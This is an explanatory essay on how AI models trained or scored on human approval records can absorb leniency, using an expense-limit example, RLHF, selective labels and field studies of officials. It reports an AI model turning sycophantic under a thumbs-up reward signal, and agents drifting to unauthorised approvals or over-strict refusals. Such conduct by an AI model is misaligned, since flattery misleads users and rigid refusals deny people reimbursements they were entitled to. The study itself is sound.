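# Training and Evaluating AI on Human Approvals That Bend the Rules

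## What a record of approvals contains

Organisations that apply rules to individual cases, such as tax offices, insurers, courts, online forums and company finance departments, keep records of what their staff decided. AI developers often train models on these records and test models by checking how often their answers match the recorded decisions. Both uses assume that staff applied the rule, but staff often approve things the rule forbids, sometimes because it fits the case badly and sometimes because approving is quicker or more pleasant than refusing. A model trained on such decisions may learn the leniency along with the rule, or instead of it. A model that developers hold strictly to the text may refuse things that the people who wrote the rule would have allowed.

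### An office with a $50 limit

Suppose a company reimburses staff up to $50 a meal on business trips. The finance director set the limit so that staff could eat properly without dining expensively at the company's expense. A reviewer in the finance office reads each claim and its receipt, then enters "approved" or "refused". One week, four claims exceed the limit, and the reviewer approves them all.

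A technician paid $64 for a plain dinner at an airport hotel. The airline had cancelled her flight home, it was past eleven at night, and no other kitchen was open. She called the reviewer the next morning to explain. If asked, the finance director would have told the reviewer to pay.

A salesman claimed $71 for a steak and two glasses of wine, although the company pays only $50. His father had died the month before, and the reviewer felt too sorry for him to send the claim back. The finance director would have felt sorry for him too, but would still have applied the limit.

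The reviewer clicked "approve" on an account manager's $58 dinner, which was eight dollars over the limit. There was nothing unusual about the dinner, but it was late on a Friday, the queue was long, and a refusal meant an email, a reply and probably an argument over the eight dollars.

The last claim came from a consultant who had spent £45 on dinner in London. The reviewer misread the amount as dollars and saw nothing wrong. The accounting software later converted the amount and stored it as about $60.

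The company's database stores each claim as a row with a date, a name, an amount and the word "approved". It does not record the phone call, the bereavement, the queue or the misread currency sign. Sorting the rows by amount does not show which dinners the director would have cut back to $50, because two of them cost less than the dinner the director would gladly have paid for.

Ramp, which sells expense-management software, ran into this problem when it built an AI agent to approve claims. According to Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, its engineers found that customers' finance teams were "frequently lenient" and approved expenses that were reasonable but not fully within policy. If the engineers had treated every customer decision as correct, the agent could have become too lenient as well.

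### Exceptions and rule-bending

The written rule is the policy, law or instruction as stated by whoever has authority to set it. In the office, this is the $50 limit. A recorded decision is what a person decided in a case, as it appears in the data. Leniency means approving or tolerating something the written rule forbids, whatever the reason. All four approvals are therefore lenient, including the London dinner, where the reviewer never noticed the breach.

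A warranted exception is leniency that the rule's author would endorse, because applying the rule would defeat its purpose. The technician's dinner is one. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that laws have to be worded generally, even on matters where no general statement is right every time. Legislators settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that some will go wrong. In those cases, Aristotle held, the right course is to decide as the legislator would have decided if present. He called this equity and compared it to the lead ruler used by the builders of Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. He blamed neither the law nor the lawmaker, since practical affairs are too varied for any general wording to cover. So a warranted exception doesn't mean the rule was badly drafted, and the company can pay for the $64 dinner and still keep the $50 limit.

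Aristotle's test depends on what the person who wrote the rule would say, not on whether the person deciding felt that the outcome was kind or fair. The salesman's steak therefore fails the test, even though the reviewer had a decent motive.

Convenient rule-bending is leniency that saves the decider effort, time or conflict and that the rule's author would not endorse. The Friday claim fits this definition. The salesman's claim fits if the reviewer mainly wanted to avoid a painful conversation. If the reviewer acted only out of pity, the leniency was still unauthorised but less self-serving. The London dinner is simply a mistake. Real motives are probably more mixed than in these examples, because a tired reviewer can easily come to believe that a $58 dinner was reasonable.

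A warranted exception differs from convenient rule-bending in the decider's reason for approving it and in what the rule's author would have said about it. An ordinary record contains neither, only facts about the claim and the outcome. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ground(less) Truth* that, more generally, people who decide cases draw on context that never reaches the dataset, such as what a social worker hears over the phone, and that the labels developers find in existing data are only stand-ins for what the deciders cared about. In the office, "approved" stands in for "the company ought to pay this", but it is a good stand-in for only one of the four claims.

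A comment box would help somewhat. But a hurried reviewer can type "justified business expense" about as fast as they can click "approve", and a reviewer who has misread a currency sign won't know there is anything to explain.

Refusals have the same defect. If a stricter colleague had turned down the technician's claim, the database would record it as "refused", just as it would a $200 champagne supper. The record includes decisions that were too strict or too lenient, with nothing to distinguish them from sound ones.

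### How recorded decisions reach a model

Developers use recorded decisions as examples to imitate, as a reward signal and as the answer key in an evaluation.

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce the decisions or actions people took in similar situations. The usual method for language models is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers feed the model a claim, measure the probability it assigns to the recorded decision, and adjust the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. They repeat this for many claims. The adjustment doesn't take the policy's $50 limit into account, so if the record shows that a $58 dinner was approved, training pushes the model towards approving $58 dinners.

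Moderators on the discussion platform Reddit settle grey areas with context, precedent and shared habits of interpretation as well as the written rules. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that a model trained on these decisions learns how moderators settle cases, not the structure of the rules. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, give a legal example in which the record is even further from what the model is meant to learn. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for the hearing. A model trained on bail records without correcting for this learns to repeat past detention decisions rather than predict who would return.

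Imitation can also happen without any training. Some systems look up similar past cases and show them to the model alongside the written policy when it makes a decision. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, kept the facts of such cases fixed and changed only the recorded outcome. Several of the models they tested shifted their decisions towards that outcome, but they detected no such shift in the largest models. Showing a model the written policy is therefore not always enough to stop it from imitating past decisions.

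The reward route uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers give the model a prompt, score its responses, and update the model so that higher-scoring responses become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. People cannot score every response by hand, so the standard recipe in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is to collect human preferences, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and use its predictions as the scores.

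In the expense office, the scores might come from the reviewer. An AI assistant recommends a decision, the reviewer accepts or overrides it, and the developers count each acceptance as a success. Any accepted recommendation then scores well, even one to pay for a dinner that the reviewer was too tired to query. Unlike imitation, which trains a model to reproduce what people did, training on these scores searches for whatever people will accept. If reviewers accept recommendations to pay more readily than recommendations to refuse, because refusals start arguments, the assistant may end up more lenient than any reviewer was when working alone.

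Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, although OpenAI's written guidance for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In what it called an early assessment, the company held the clicks and several other changes jointly responsible. Users who click a thumbs-up are also not applying a rule to a case, so the episode is better evidence about how approvals can skew training than about rule-bending.

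The third use comes after training, when evaluators give the model cases that people have already decided. They compute the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the model's decision matches the human one. This treats the record as an answer key, so a model that turns down the account manager's $58 dinner, as the policy requires, is marked wrong.

*Watch Your Language* (2023), an early test of language models as forum moderators, compared a model's decisions with those of human moderators. On a large Reddit news forum, human moderators had not removed a comment calling another user an idiot, although it clearly broke the forum's rules. The model flagged the comment, and the comparison counted the flag as a false alarm. The researchers noticed this when they reviewed the disagreements by hand. O'Herlihy and Català call the general problem the "Agreement Trap". They point out that when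 rules allow more than one decision, a low agreement rate combines errors by the model, differences between moderators and real ambiguity in the rules, each of which needs a different remedy.

Errors, as well as leniency, can make an answer key depart from the rule. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited public tests of whether AI systems apply written policies correctly. In a tax test, the program that produced the reference answers left out the form's instruction to enter zero in place of a negative result, so the scorer rejected an answer that followed the form. In a scheduling test, the task allowed at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the scoring program allowed twenty-four and passed schedules that broke the limit. A disagreement between a model and a key may therefore come from an error in the key, an error by the model, or a lenient reviewer.

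A developer may also use one part of the office's record to train a model and the rest to test it. If the model has learned the reviewer's leniency, its agreement rate will be high because the same leniency runs through the test cases. The link between training and testing is sometimes more direct. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a driving benchmark that does not penalize a violation if the human driver also committed it, and training labels that carry over this exemption.

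### Two opposite errors

A model can copy leniency that nobody authorised. If a human reviewer approves claims over the limit on bad Fridays, a model that has learned to do so approves every similar claim on any day. Staff notice which claims get paid, and the limit in practice soon becomes about $60, a figure that no one with authority over the budget chose.

A model can also enforce a rule where its author would have made an exception. The stranded technician gets a refusal that quotes the policy accurately, and she has to pay for a plain dinner that the limit was never meant to stop. Language models sometimes judge breaches more strictly than people do, so this error deserves as much attention as the other. The agreement rate does little to distinguish either error from a sound decision. If a model refuses both the $58 dinner and the $64 dinner, both refusals count equally as disagreements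 with the record, though the finance director would uphold one and overrule the other.

Wrongful refusals are noticed sooner than wrongful approvals. The technician will complain, and somebody will look at her claim again. Nobody complains about a dinner the company should not have paid for, so unauthorised leniency can go on for a long time before an audit finds it. The company may be tempted to correct only the mistakes it hears about, which would push the model steadily towards approving.

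Simple fixes for one error tend to produce the other. If the developers delete every approval above $50 from the training data, they remove both the Friday claim and the technician's claim, and the model gets no examples of exceptions. If they keep everything, exceptions and lapses carry the same label. Ramp took a middle course. Its staff reviewed sets of cases and determined the correct decision for each, using only information available in the company's system. This removes the effects of sympathy and haste, but it can also remove an exception that rests on a phone call, because the call is not in the system. Ramp's agent can also answer "needs review" and pass an unclear claim to a person. That is probably the best available outcome for the technician, as long as the agent flags her claim as unclear and the reviewer has time to call her back.

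## Why approvals alone do not reveal the rule

Suppose the finance director wants to know how lenient the expense office has become and has only the claims database. The director can calculate what share of the claims above $50 the reviewers approved. That share depends both on how many of those claims deserved an exception and on how many of the others the reviewers let through.

Let *e* be the share of over-limit claims with a warranted exception, and let *l* be the share of the remaining over-limit claims that reviewers approve anyway. If reviewers approve every warranted exception, their approval rate for over-limit claims is

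*e* + (1 − *e*)*l*

In a lax office, one over-limit claim in five has a warranted exception (*e* = 0.2), and reviewers approve three-quarters of the rest (*l* = 0.75). The approval rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. In a strict office, whose technicians often get stranded at airports, four over-limit claims in five have a warranted exception (*e* = 0.8), and reviewers refuse all the others (*l* = 0). The approval rate is again 80%.

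Ten more years of claims would give the director a more precise figure than 80%, but would not show which office this is, because the approval rate depends on two unknowns. Every value of *e* from 0 to 0.8 fits, each with its own *l*. If half the claims deserve an exception, for instance, reviewers must be approving 60% of the rest. The range widens if reviewers sometimes refuse claims they should have paid. In a harsh office, every over-limit claim might deserve payment and reviewers might wrongly refuse a fifth of them, which also gives 80%.

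Breaking the claims down by city or job title leaves the same problem within each group. If reviewers approve 95% of over-limit dinners at airports and 70% of those downtown, travellers at airports may have better reasons, or reviewers may feel sorrier for them.

### Scoring an agent against the record

Of 1,000 claims from the lax office, 800 are within the limit, and the reviewers approve them all. Another 40 exceed it with a warranted exception, and the reviewers approve those too. The remaining 160 exceed it without one, and the reviewers approve 120 and refuse 40. The database therefore holds 960 approvals and 40 refusals.

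An agent that applies the rule and its exceptions correctly approves 840 claims and refuses 160. It matches the record on those 840 approvals and on the record's 40 refusals, for an agreement rate of 88%. An agent that approves every claim without reading it matches all 960 approvals and scores 96%. A third agent, which refuses every claim above $50, scores 84%.

The table compares these scores with the share of claims each agent decides as the director would have. The strict office has the same 960 approvals and 40 refusals, but the director there would endorse every decision.

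| Agent | Lax office: agrees with record | Lax office: correct | Strict office: agrees with record | Strict office: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 96% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Applies the rule and its exceptions | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses everything above $50 | 84% | 96% | 84% | 84% |

In the lax office, the agent that approves everything has the highest agreement rate and the lowest correctness. The agent that never makes an exception wrongs 40 people in the lax office and 160 in the strict office, but its agreement rate is 84% in both.

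The 800 easy claims raise all three agents' agreement scores. If evaluators score only the over-limit claims, the agent that approves everything agrees with the record 80% of the time, the correct agent 40% and the rigid one 20%. Testing on the hard cases, which is usually good advice, widens the gaps in this misleading ranking. The agent that approves everything scores higher than the correct agent whenever reviewers approve more than half of the claims they should refuse.

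### From mostly lenient to always lenient

An agent trained on the lax office's record can become more lenient than the reviewers were. Suppose it sees only the receipt, and nothing on the receipt distinguishes one over-limit claim from another. The most it can learn is that reviewers approve such claims 80% of the time. If the developers have it give the most likely decision, it approves all 200 claims, including every claim that had no good excuse, while the reviewers approved only 75% of those.

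Better information about exceptions would not prevent this. An agent that recognised the 40 warranted claims perfectly would learn that reviewers always approve them and approve 75% of the other 160. It would still approve both groups, because 75% is more than half. To refuse any of the 160, it would have to know what distinguished the 40 of them that reviewers refused, which may only have been that they arrived on a quiet morning.

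Choosing the most likely decision can also make an agent too rigid. If the reviewers had approved only 40 of the 160 unwarranted claims, they would have approved 40% of over-limit claims overall. An agent that could not tell the claims apart would then refuse all 200, including the 40 the director would have paid. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that when cases are hard to tell apart, even the best possible classifier can predict one label nearly always, although the labels in its training data were close to evenly split.

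*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in American voter records. A commercial vendor estimates the probability that each voter belongs to each racial group, then labels the voter with the most likely one. In North Carolina, where many voters state their race when they register, the vendor's labels undercounted African-American voters by 28.2%. Faulty probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and picking the most likely label accounted for the other 11.9. The researchers also proved that better-calibrated probabilities do not remove this second part unless the model can identify every case with certainty.

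Developers could have the agent approve over-limit claims at random, 80% of the time. That would restore the office's overall approval rate, but the agent would match the record on only 68% of those claims instead of 80%. A stranded technician would also face a one-in-five chance of being refused at random.

Training on human preferences can exaggerate a majority much further. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) analysed the standard method, which also penalises the model for drifting away from its starting version, with a setting called β controlling the size of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to give either of two responses, and a share *p* of raters prefer one of them, the model that best meets this objective gives that response with odds of *p*/(1 − *p*) raised to the power 1/β. Developers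 commonly set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters raises odds of four to one to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time.

Developers sometimes want an agent to side with the majority. Slocum and colleagues point out that when raters disagree through random error, exaggerating the majority view removes the errors, much as a vote would. If reviewers wrongly approved only one in ten of the claims that didn't deserve an exception, an agent trained this way would apply the limit more faithfully than they did, provided it could tell which claims did deserve one.

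### Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

Developers could instead try to infer the reviewers' goal from their behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and have the agent pursue it. If the system correctly inferred that the reviewers wanted to protect the travel budget, it could treat the Friday approvals as mistakes and leave them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation according to what the person wants. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and fatigue. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces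 that behaviour whatever the person wants.

The reviewer may want to protect the budget but get careless on Fridays, or may want to keep colleagues happy and be good at it. The reviewer may even want to waste the company's money and have made the 40 refusals by mistake. All three accounts predict the same 960 approvals.

The simplest account of a person's behavior is not necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward function and the planner. Some of the shortest programs describe people in useless ways. In one, the person wants nothing and the planner is just a list of what they do. In another, the person wants exactly what they do at every moment and so never makes a mistake. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in a sensible account also adds almost nothing to its length,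 but it turns someone who pursues a goal well into someone who pursues the opposite goal and always fails.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account needs a longer program because it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates. This claim is a conjecture, which they support with arguments from psychology. Their results on simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

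Their poker example shows how opposite goals can lead to the same act. Alice has a very strong hand, but her opponent Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar view in a post on what he called the easy goal inference problem. He imagined a developer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He argued that even then, nobody knows in general how to extract a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. A more accurate model of the person only makes a system better at imitating them. To do better than the person, the system needs an account of which actions were mistakes.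 Predictive accuracy doesn't help identify them, because a perfect model predicts the mistakes too.

How much of this applies to an expense office is debatable. Christiano accepted that in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally, a simple model of their errors has been good enough. People also judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can do this because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The two call these normative assumptions and say that observation cannot supply them. A company has some of these assumptions in writing. Its policy rules out the theory that reviewers are supposed to waste money, but it does not settle whether approving a particular $64 dinner was a mistake or an exception.

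### Proxy labels

Developers who never try to infer a goal still make an assumption of this kind when they choose what to train on. Guerdan and colleagues use "proxy label" for a stand-in such as "approved" and "target" for what it represents. They divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the recorded data relate to the target. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the resulting label. Cases kept out of training can test only the prediction step, because they are labeled with the same proxy.

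Many developers take the measurement step without noticing, by using "approved" as the right answer. Researchers do this too. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with help from predictive models, and 66 of them treated the proxy and the target as the same thing.

One recommended check, the Oracle Test, comes from work on child-welfare screening. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. In the lax office, such a model would always agree with the record and would pay 120 unwarranted claims in every thousand, so making the model more accurate would not solve the problem.

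Developers can also compare a model's predictions with other recorded outcomes that should reflect the same target. For example, an expense agent trained on approvals should also predict which dinners a client agreed to pay for when the company billed the client. If it does, that is some evidence that approvals are a good proxy, although the client's accounts staff may also check bills less carefully when they are tired on Fridays.

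### Outcomes seen only for approved cases

A bank can avoid copying its loan officers' approvals by training a model on repayment instead. The officers' opinions still affect the data, though, because the bank learns whether someone repays only if an officer granted the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty, which also affects the bail records described earlier.

A model trained on such data learns how often people repay given that an officer chose to lend to them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this differs from how often applicants in general would repay. Officers may have rejected some applicants because of something in the interview that was not recorded in the file, so the applicants they accepted can be safer than others with identical paperwork. The same problem affects testing. Researchers cited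 in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy for all applicants.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a consultant to a lender. Where the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, he could check it against repayment data, because the officers had made the loans it would have refused. He had no such data where the system was more lenient, because the officers had refused those loans. The uncertainty about such a system grows with the share of cases that people refused and the system would approve.

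So follow-up data can show when the loan officers are too lenient, but not when they are too strict, because a rejected borrower cannot prove that he would have repaid. In the expense office, the stranded technician can at least complain and produce her cancelled boarding pass.

Training a model to predict outcomes instead of decisions can even reverse what it learns. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, modelled police officers who are biased against African Americans and who also choose whom to search partly from signs that nobody records, such as nervous behaviour. A model trained to predict whom the officers search inherits their bias, but one trained to predict whether a search finds contraband becomes more favourable to African Americans as the officers become more biased. This happens because biased officers search African Americans on weaker suspicion, so more of those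 searches find nothing, and the model learns to predict a lower chance of finding contraband.

The same reasoning applies to a loan officer who is lenient towards regular customers. A model trained on her approvals learns to favour regulars too. If the model is trained on repayments instead, its data include the weak loans she made to regulars, but only those strangers who impressed her in person. It may therefore rate regulars as riskier, relative to strangers, than it would have if she had treated both alike. This effect depends on the officer having information relevant to repayment that is missing from the data.

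A lender can get some of the missing outcomes by making a few loans it would otherwise refuse. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues showed in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) that a system with a fixed cut-off can stay wrong indefinitely about people below it, because it never sees how they would have turned out. They recommend adding some randomness to the decisions so that every group of applicants has a chance of approval. The experiment costs eight dollars for a $58 dinner, but courts could hardly release defendants at random to learn what they would do.

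### What breaks the tie

The text of the rule is usually the easiest extra information to get. An evaluator who knows the $50 limit can set aside the 800 ordinary claims and see that the other 160 of the 960 approvals need an explanation. But the text does not give the value of *e*, so the evaluator still cannot tell the lax office from the strict one.

Stated reasons can reveal the rule if somebody can check them. "Flight cancelled, no other kitchen open" can be checked against an airline's records, while "justified business expense" could accompany any of the 160 approvals. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about Alice. Anyone who could read the procedure in her head would know whether she was after the money or Bob, but only if its labels meant what they appeared to mean. Developers can also include explanations in the training examples, as in some fine-tuning experiments.

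Differences between reviewers offer another clue if the software assigns claims at random, because each reviewer then gets about the same share of warranted exceptions. Suppose one reviewer approves 80% of over-limit claims and another approves 35%. If the stricter reviewer approves every warranted exception, *e* is at most 0.35, and the more lenient one approves at least 69% of the claims that have no excuse. The calculation fails if the stricter reviewer rejects claims from stranded technicians. The comparison shows that the two apply different standards, but not whose standard is closer to the director's.

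Researchers also use such differences to get around selective labels. The method in *The Selective Labels Problem*, called contraction, starts with the most lenient judge, because that judge's cases have the most complete outcomes. The model marks the riskiest defendants this judge released for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare how many defendants fail under the model and under the stricter judge without guessing what any detained person would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes this use of varying leniency. When deciders act on unrecorded information, the results in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) give only a range for a model's performance, and an exact figure requires further assumptions.

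Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence of the rule than it looks. Some methods fill in missing outcomes by assuming that experts are right when they consistently reject a case. If every reviewer in an expense office lets small overruns through on Fridays, a similar assumption about approvals would treat those decisions as correct even though they break the rule.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) works out which assumptions are needed to show that an official has made mistakes. Without any assumptions, researchers can explain every pattern of bail decisions by saying that the judge has unusual preferences or knows something the researchers do not. Rambachan assumed that certain facts, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to judges only as evidence of risk. Because New York City assigns cases to judges almost at random, he could also estimate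 the highest rate at which detained defendants could have failed to appear if released. Some judges released groups of defendants who failed to appear more often than that, while detaining others of the same race. He concluded that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in predicting who would fail to appear.

The director could make a simpler assumption of the same kind, that when a reviewer opens a claim doesn't affect whether the company should pay it. Then, if reviewers approve randomly assigned claims more often on Friday evenings, their standards have changed.

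An audit measures the missing quantity directly. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls systematic label bias "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, and suggests that closer analysis of a subset of records can uncover it. In the expense office, an auditor would pick some of the over-limit approvals at random, telephone the claimants and ask the director to rule on each. If a share *w* of these approvals is warranted and the overall approval rate is *a*, then *e* = *aw* and *l* = *a*(1 − *w*)/(1 − *aw*). In the strict office *w* is 1, and in the lax office it is one-quarter, which recovers *e* = 0.2 and *l* = 0.75.

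The auditor can tell these two offices apart with a small sample. If the auditor draws five approvals in the lax office, the chance that all five are warranted is less than one in a thousand. Estimating *l* precisely takes more calls, and the auditor has to make them while people still remember their dinners. The formula also assumes that reviewers never refuse a warranted claim, so the auditor should call some of the people whose claims were refused to check this.

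## Field studies of officials and workplaces that bend rules

Sociologists and economists have studied rule-bending in courts, hospitals and factories, and on patrols, by watching people at work, asking them to explain their decisions, or comparing the records of colleagues who handled similar cases. One school of thought attributes leniency to the pressure of the work, and another to the decider's opinion of the person asking. The difference matters to anyone training a model on these decisions, because leniency that depends on the length of the queue leaves a different pattern in the data from leniency that depends on the applicant's manner, story or race.

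### Routines that become policy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face. He argued that their decisions, and the routines they invent to cope, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, a legislature can promise every applicant an individual assessment, but a clerk with a full waiting room may have time for only a brief one.

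These workers have a good deal of frontline discretion, the freedom that officials and staff have in applying rules to the cases they handle directly. Lipsky attributed their use of it to their working conditions. They lack the time and staff to do the job as described. One observer he cites saw a criminal court handle 72% of its cases in a minute or less each. Extra resources bring extra demand, much as new lanes on the Long Island Expressway filled with traffic until it was as congested as before. The agencies' goals are vague or conflicting, and it is hard to measure whether they have been met. Most clients cannot go elsewhere, so workers face few consequences when a client is unhappy.

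More rules do not necessarily reduce this freedom. Lipsky described welfare regulations so long and so often revised that staff could enforce only the most basic ones. Police officers could not make an arrest for every offence they saw. The result is an enforcement gap, the difference between what a rule forbids and what officials penalise. The gap is poor evidence of what lawmakers want, because they may be content for police to ignore a rolling stop at an empty junction, or they may never have paid for enough officers to enforce the rule.

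Managers often know about the shortcuts and need them. Lipsky pointed out that practices contrary to an agency's policy can keep the agency running. He also described police officers who punished an unpopular superior by enforcing every traffic and parking rule, which infuriated the public. An agency that used a model to apply every rule to the letter could unintentionally provoke the same anger.

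Doctors at Veterans Administration hospitals thought the rule against treating outpatients was medically wrong, and they found a way round it. The rule existed partly because Congress did not want the hospitals to compete with private practice. An exception allowed treatment before an expected admission, such as blood tests ahead of surgery, and doctors used it for many patients who were never admitted. When the agency began to permit outpatient care, the number of patients on one hospital's pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73 in five months, and 51 patients moved straight to the new programme. Lipsky inferred from the fall that the expected admissions had been fictitious.

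It is hard to say whether these exceptions were warranted. The doctors may well have been right about what their patients needed, but they defeated one of the rule's purposes, which was to protect private practice. The agency's later change of policy suggests that it came to share their view, but doesn't show that it would have agreed at the time. Before then, a model trained on the pre-admission list would have learned that these patients were waiting for a bed.

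Workers under pressure also bend rules against the people they serve. A 1972 Massachusetts law required schools to plan for children with special needs regardless of cost. The state did not provide the money, and local school systems considered cost anyway. A model trained on their records would offer less than the law requires, for much the same reason that one trained on the Friday approvals would approve more than the expense policy allows.

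### Judging who deserves a break

Lipsky noticed that police officers tended to be lenient with offenders who seemed sorry and harsh with those who seemed disrespectful. He attributed this mainly to danger, because officers took disrespect as a warning that a person might resist. Maynard-Moody and Musheno gave more weight to moral judgement in their 2003 book *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, for which they collected stories from police officers, teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors.

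They contrasted two accounts of frontline work. In the "state agent" account, workers apply policy, and the problem is how far they stray from it. In the "citizen agent" account, workers judge what sort of person they are dealing with before deciding what to do about the rules. The storytellers described going well beyond the rules for people they thought worthy and applying the rules strictly to others. A refusal that follows the policy exactly may therefore reflect the worker's low opinion of the applicant.

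Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2015), in *'Playing the rules'*, say their work challenges the dominance of the state-agent account without denying its importance, since frontline workers cannot escape responsibility for the power the state gives them. They argue that the way workers play the rules produces both fair and unfair results locally. Someone who gets help the rules would have denied may have needed it badly, while someone with the same need but a worse manner goes without.

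Workers' stories are good evidence of how they see themselves but weaker evidence of what they usually do. A counsellor is more likely to remember, and tell a researcher about, a client she fought the system to help than the many files she approved with little scrutiny. Checking such accounts requires records of many decisions and a way to tell which ones departed from the rule.

### Speeding tickets in Florida

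The Florida Highway Patrol's tickets come close to meeting that need. Fines rise in steps with the driver's speed over the limit. Goncalves reports in *Racial Bias in Policing* that in most counties a driver pays $135 for going 9 miles per hour over and $205 for going 10 or more over. An officer usually knows the driver's speed before the stop but chooses what speed to write on the ticket. More than 30% of tickets are for exactly 9 over, and fewer than 1% are for 8 or for 10.

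Economists call a pile-up like this bunching. About a third of officers write almost no tickets for 9 over the limit, and the others are evidently catching faster drivers and writing down a lower speed. If the bunching came from drivers who know the fines and hold their speed just below the step, it would appear in every officer's tickets.

The tickets do not record the true speed, so the researchers had to work it out. Let *F*(*k*) be the share of ticketed drivers who were really going *k* miles per hour over the limit, and let *P*(*k*) be the chance that the officer charges such a driver with 9. For speeds of 9 and above, the share of tickets written for 9 is

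*F*(9) + the sum, over every speed *k* above 9, of *F*(*k*) × *P*(*k*)

As in the expense office, a single observed share depends on two unknowns, here how fast people drove and how often officers gave them a discount. Strict officers never give discounts, so for them *P* is zero and their tickets show the true speeds. If lenient officers on the same beats and shifts ticket similar drivers, the same speeds apply to those drivers, and any excess at 9 in the lenient officers' tickets must be discounts.

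Goncalves and Mello (2018), in an early version of *A Few Bad Apples?*, checked that assumption on 1.1 million tickets from 1,591 officers. Lenient and strict officers wrote roughly the same number of tickets a day. Among stops at the same place and time, a driver's characteristics did little to predict whether the officer was lenient or strict. The data did not include warnings, however, so the comparison would be biased if strict officers let slower drivers go with a warning more often than lenient officers did.

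White drivers got the discounts more often. Econofact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), a summary of the findings, reports that 34% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, against 25% for minority (Black and Hispanic) drivers. Differences in speed could explain part of the gap. Strict officers' tickets showed that minority drivers were going about 1.5 mph faster overall, but only 0.4 mph faster among similar drivers in the same county. To remove the effect of speed, Goncalves and Mello subtracted the racial gap in tickets for 9 over among strict officers from the gap among lenient ones. Lenient officers still favoured white drivers by about six percentage points. Overall, 45% of lenient officers' tickets were for 9 over.

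The economists then repeated the subtraction for each officer. The published paper, *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021), estimates that 42% of officers discriminate, meaning they treat drivers stopped at the same speed differently because of race. Many of the others show no favour to white drivers only because they show no favour to anyone. In the 2018 version, the median officer's gap was about three points, small enough that the officer might not know of it, and the gap at the 90th percentile was nearly 13 points.

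Some of the statewide gap comes from where officers work. The strictest officers are more common in counties with many minority drivers, so minority drivers more often meet an officer who gives no breaks. Removing the 5% of officers with the worst measures would barely change the gap, but the economists calculated that sending the most lenient officers to those counties would almost eliminate it.

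Other police forces may have different habits. Anbarci and Lee's *Speed Discounting and Racial Disparities* found that minority officers in Boston discounted less than their colleagues for all drivers, and less still for minority drivers. In Florida, minority officers discriminated less on average than white officers. A correction based on one police force's tickets could therefore make another's worse.

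### What a model would learn from the charged speeds

A model trained on the Florida tickets would wrongly learn that about a third of ticketed drivers were going exactly 9 mph over the limit and hardly any were going 10 over, because those are the speeds recorded on the tickets. In later work on a similar set of tickets, Goncalves and Mello estimated that only 0.5% went to drivers who were really going 9 over. About 34% of the tickets were for that speed, so only around one in seventy of those was accurate. Drivers ticketed for 9 over had been going about 18 over on average.

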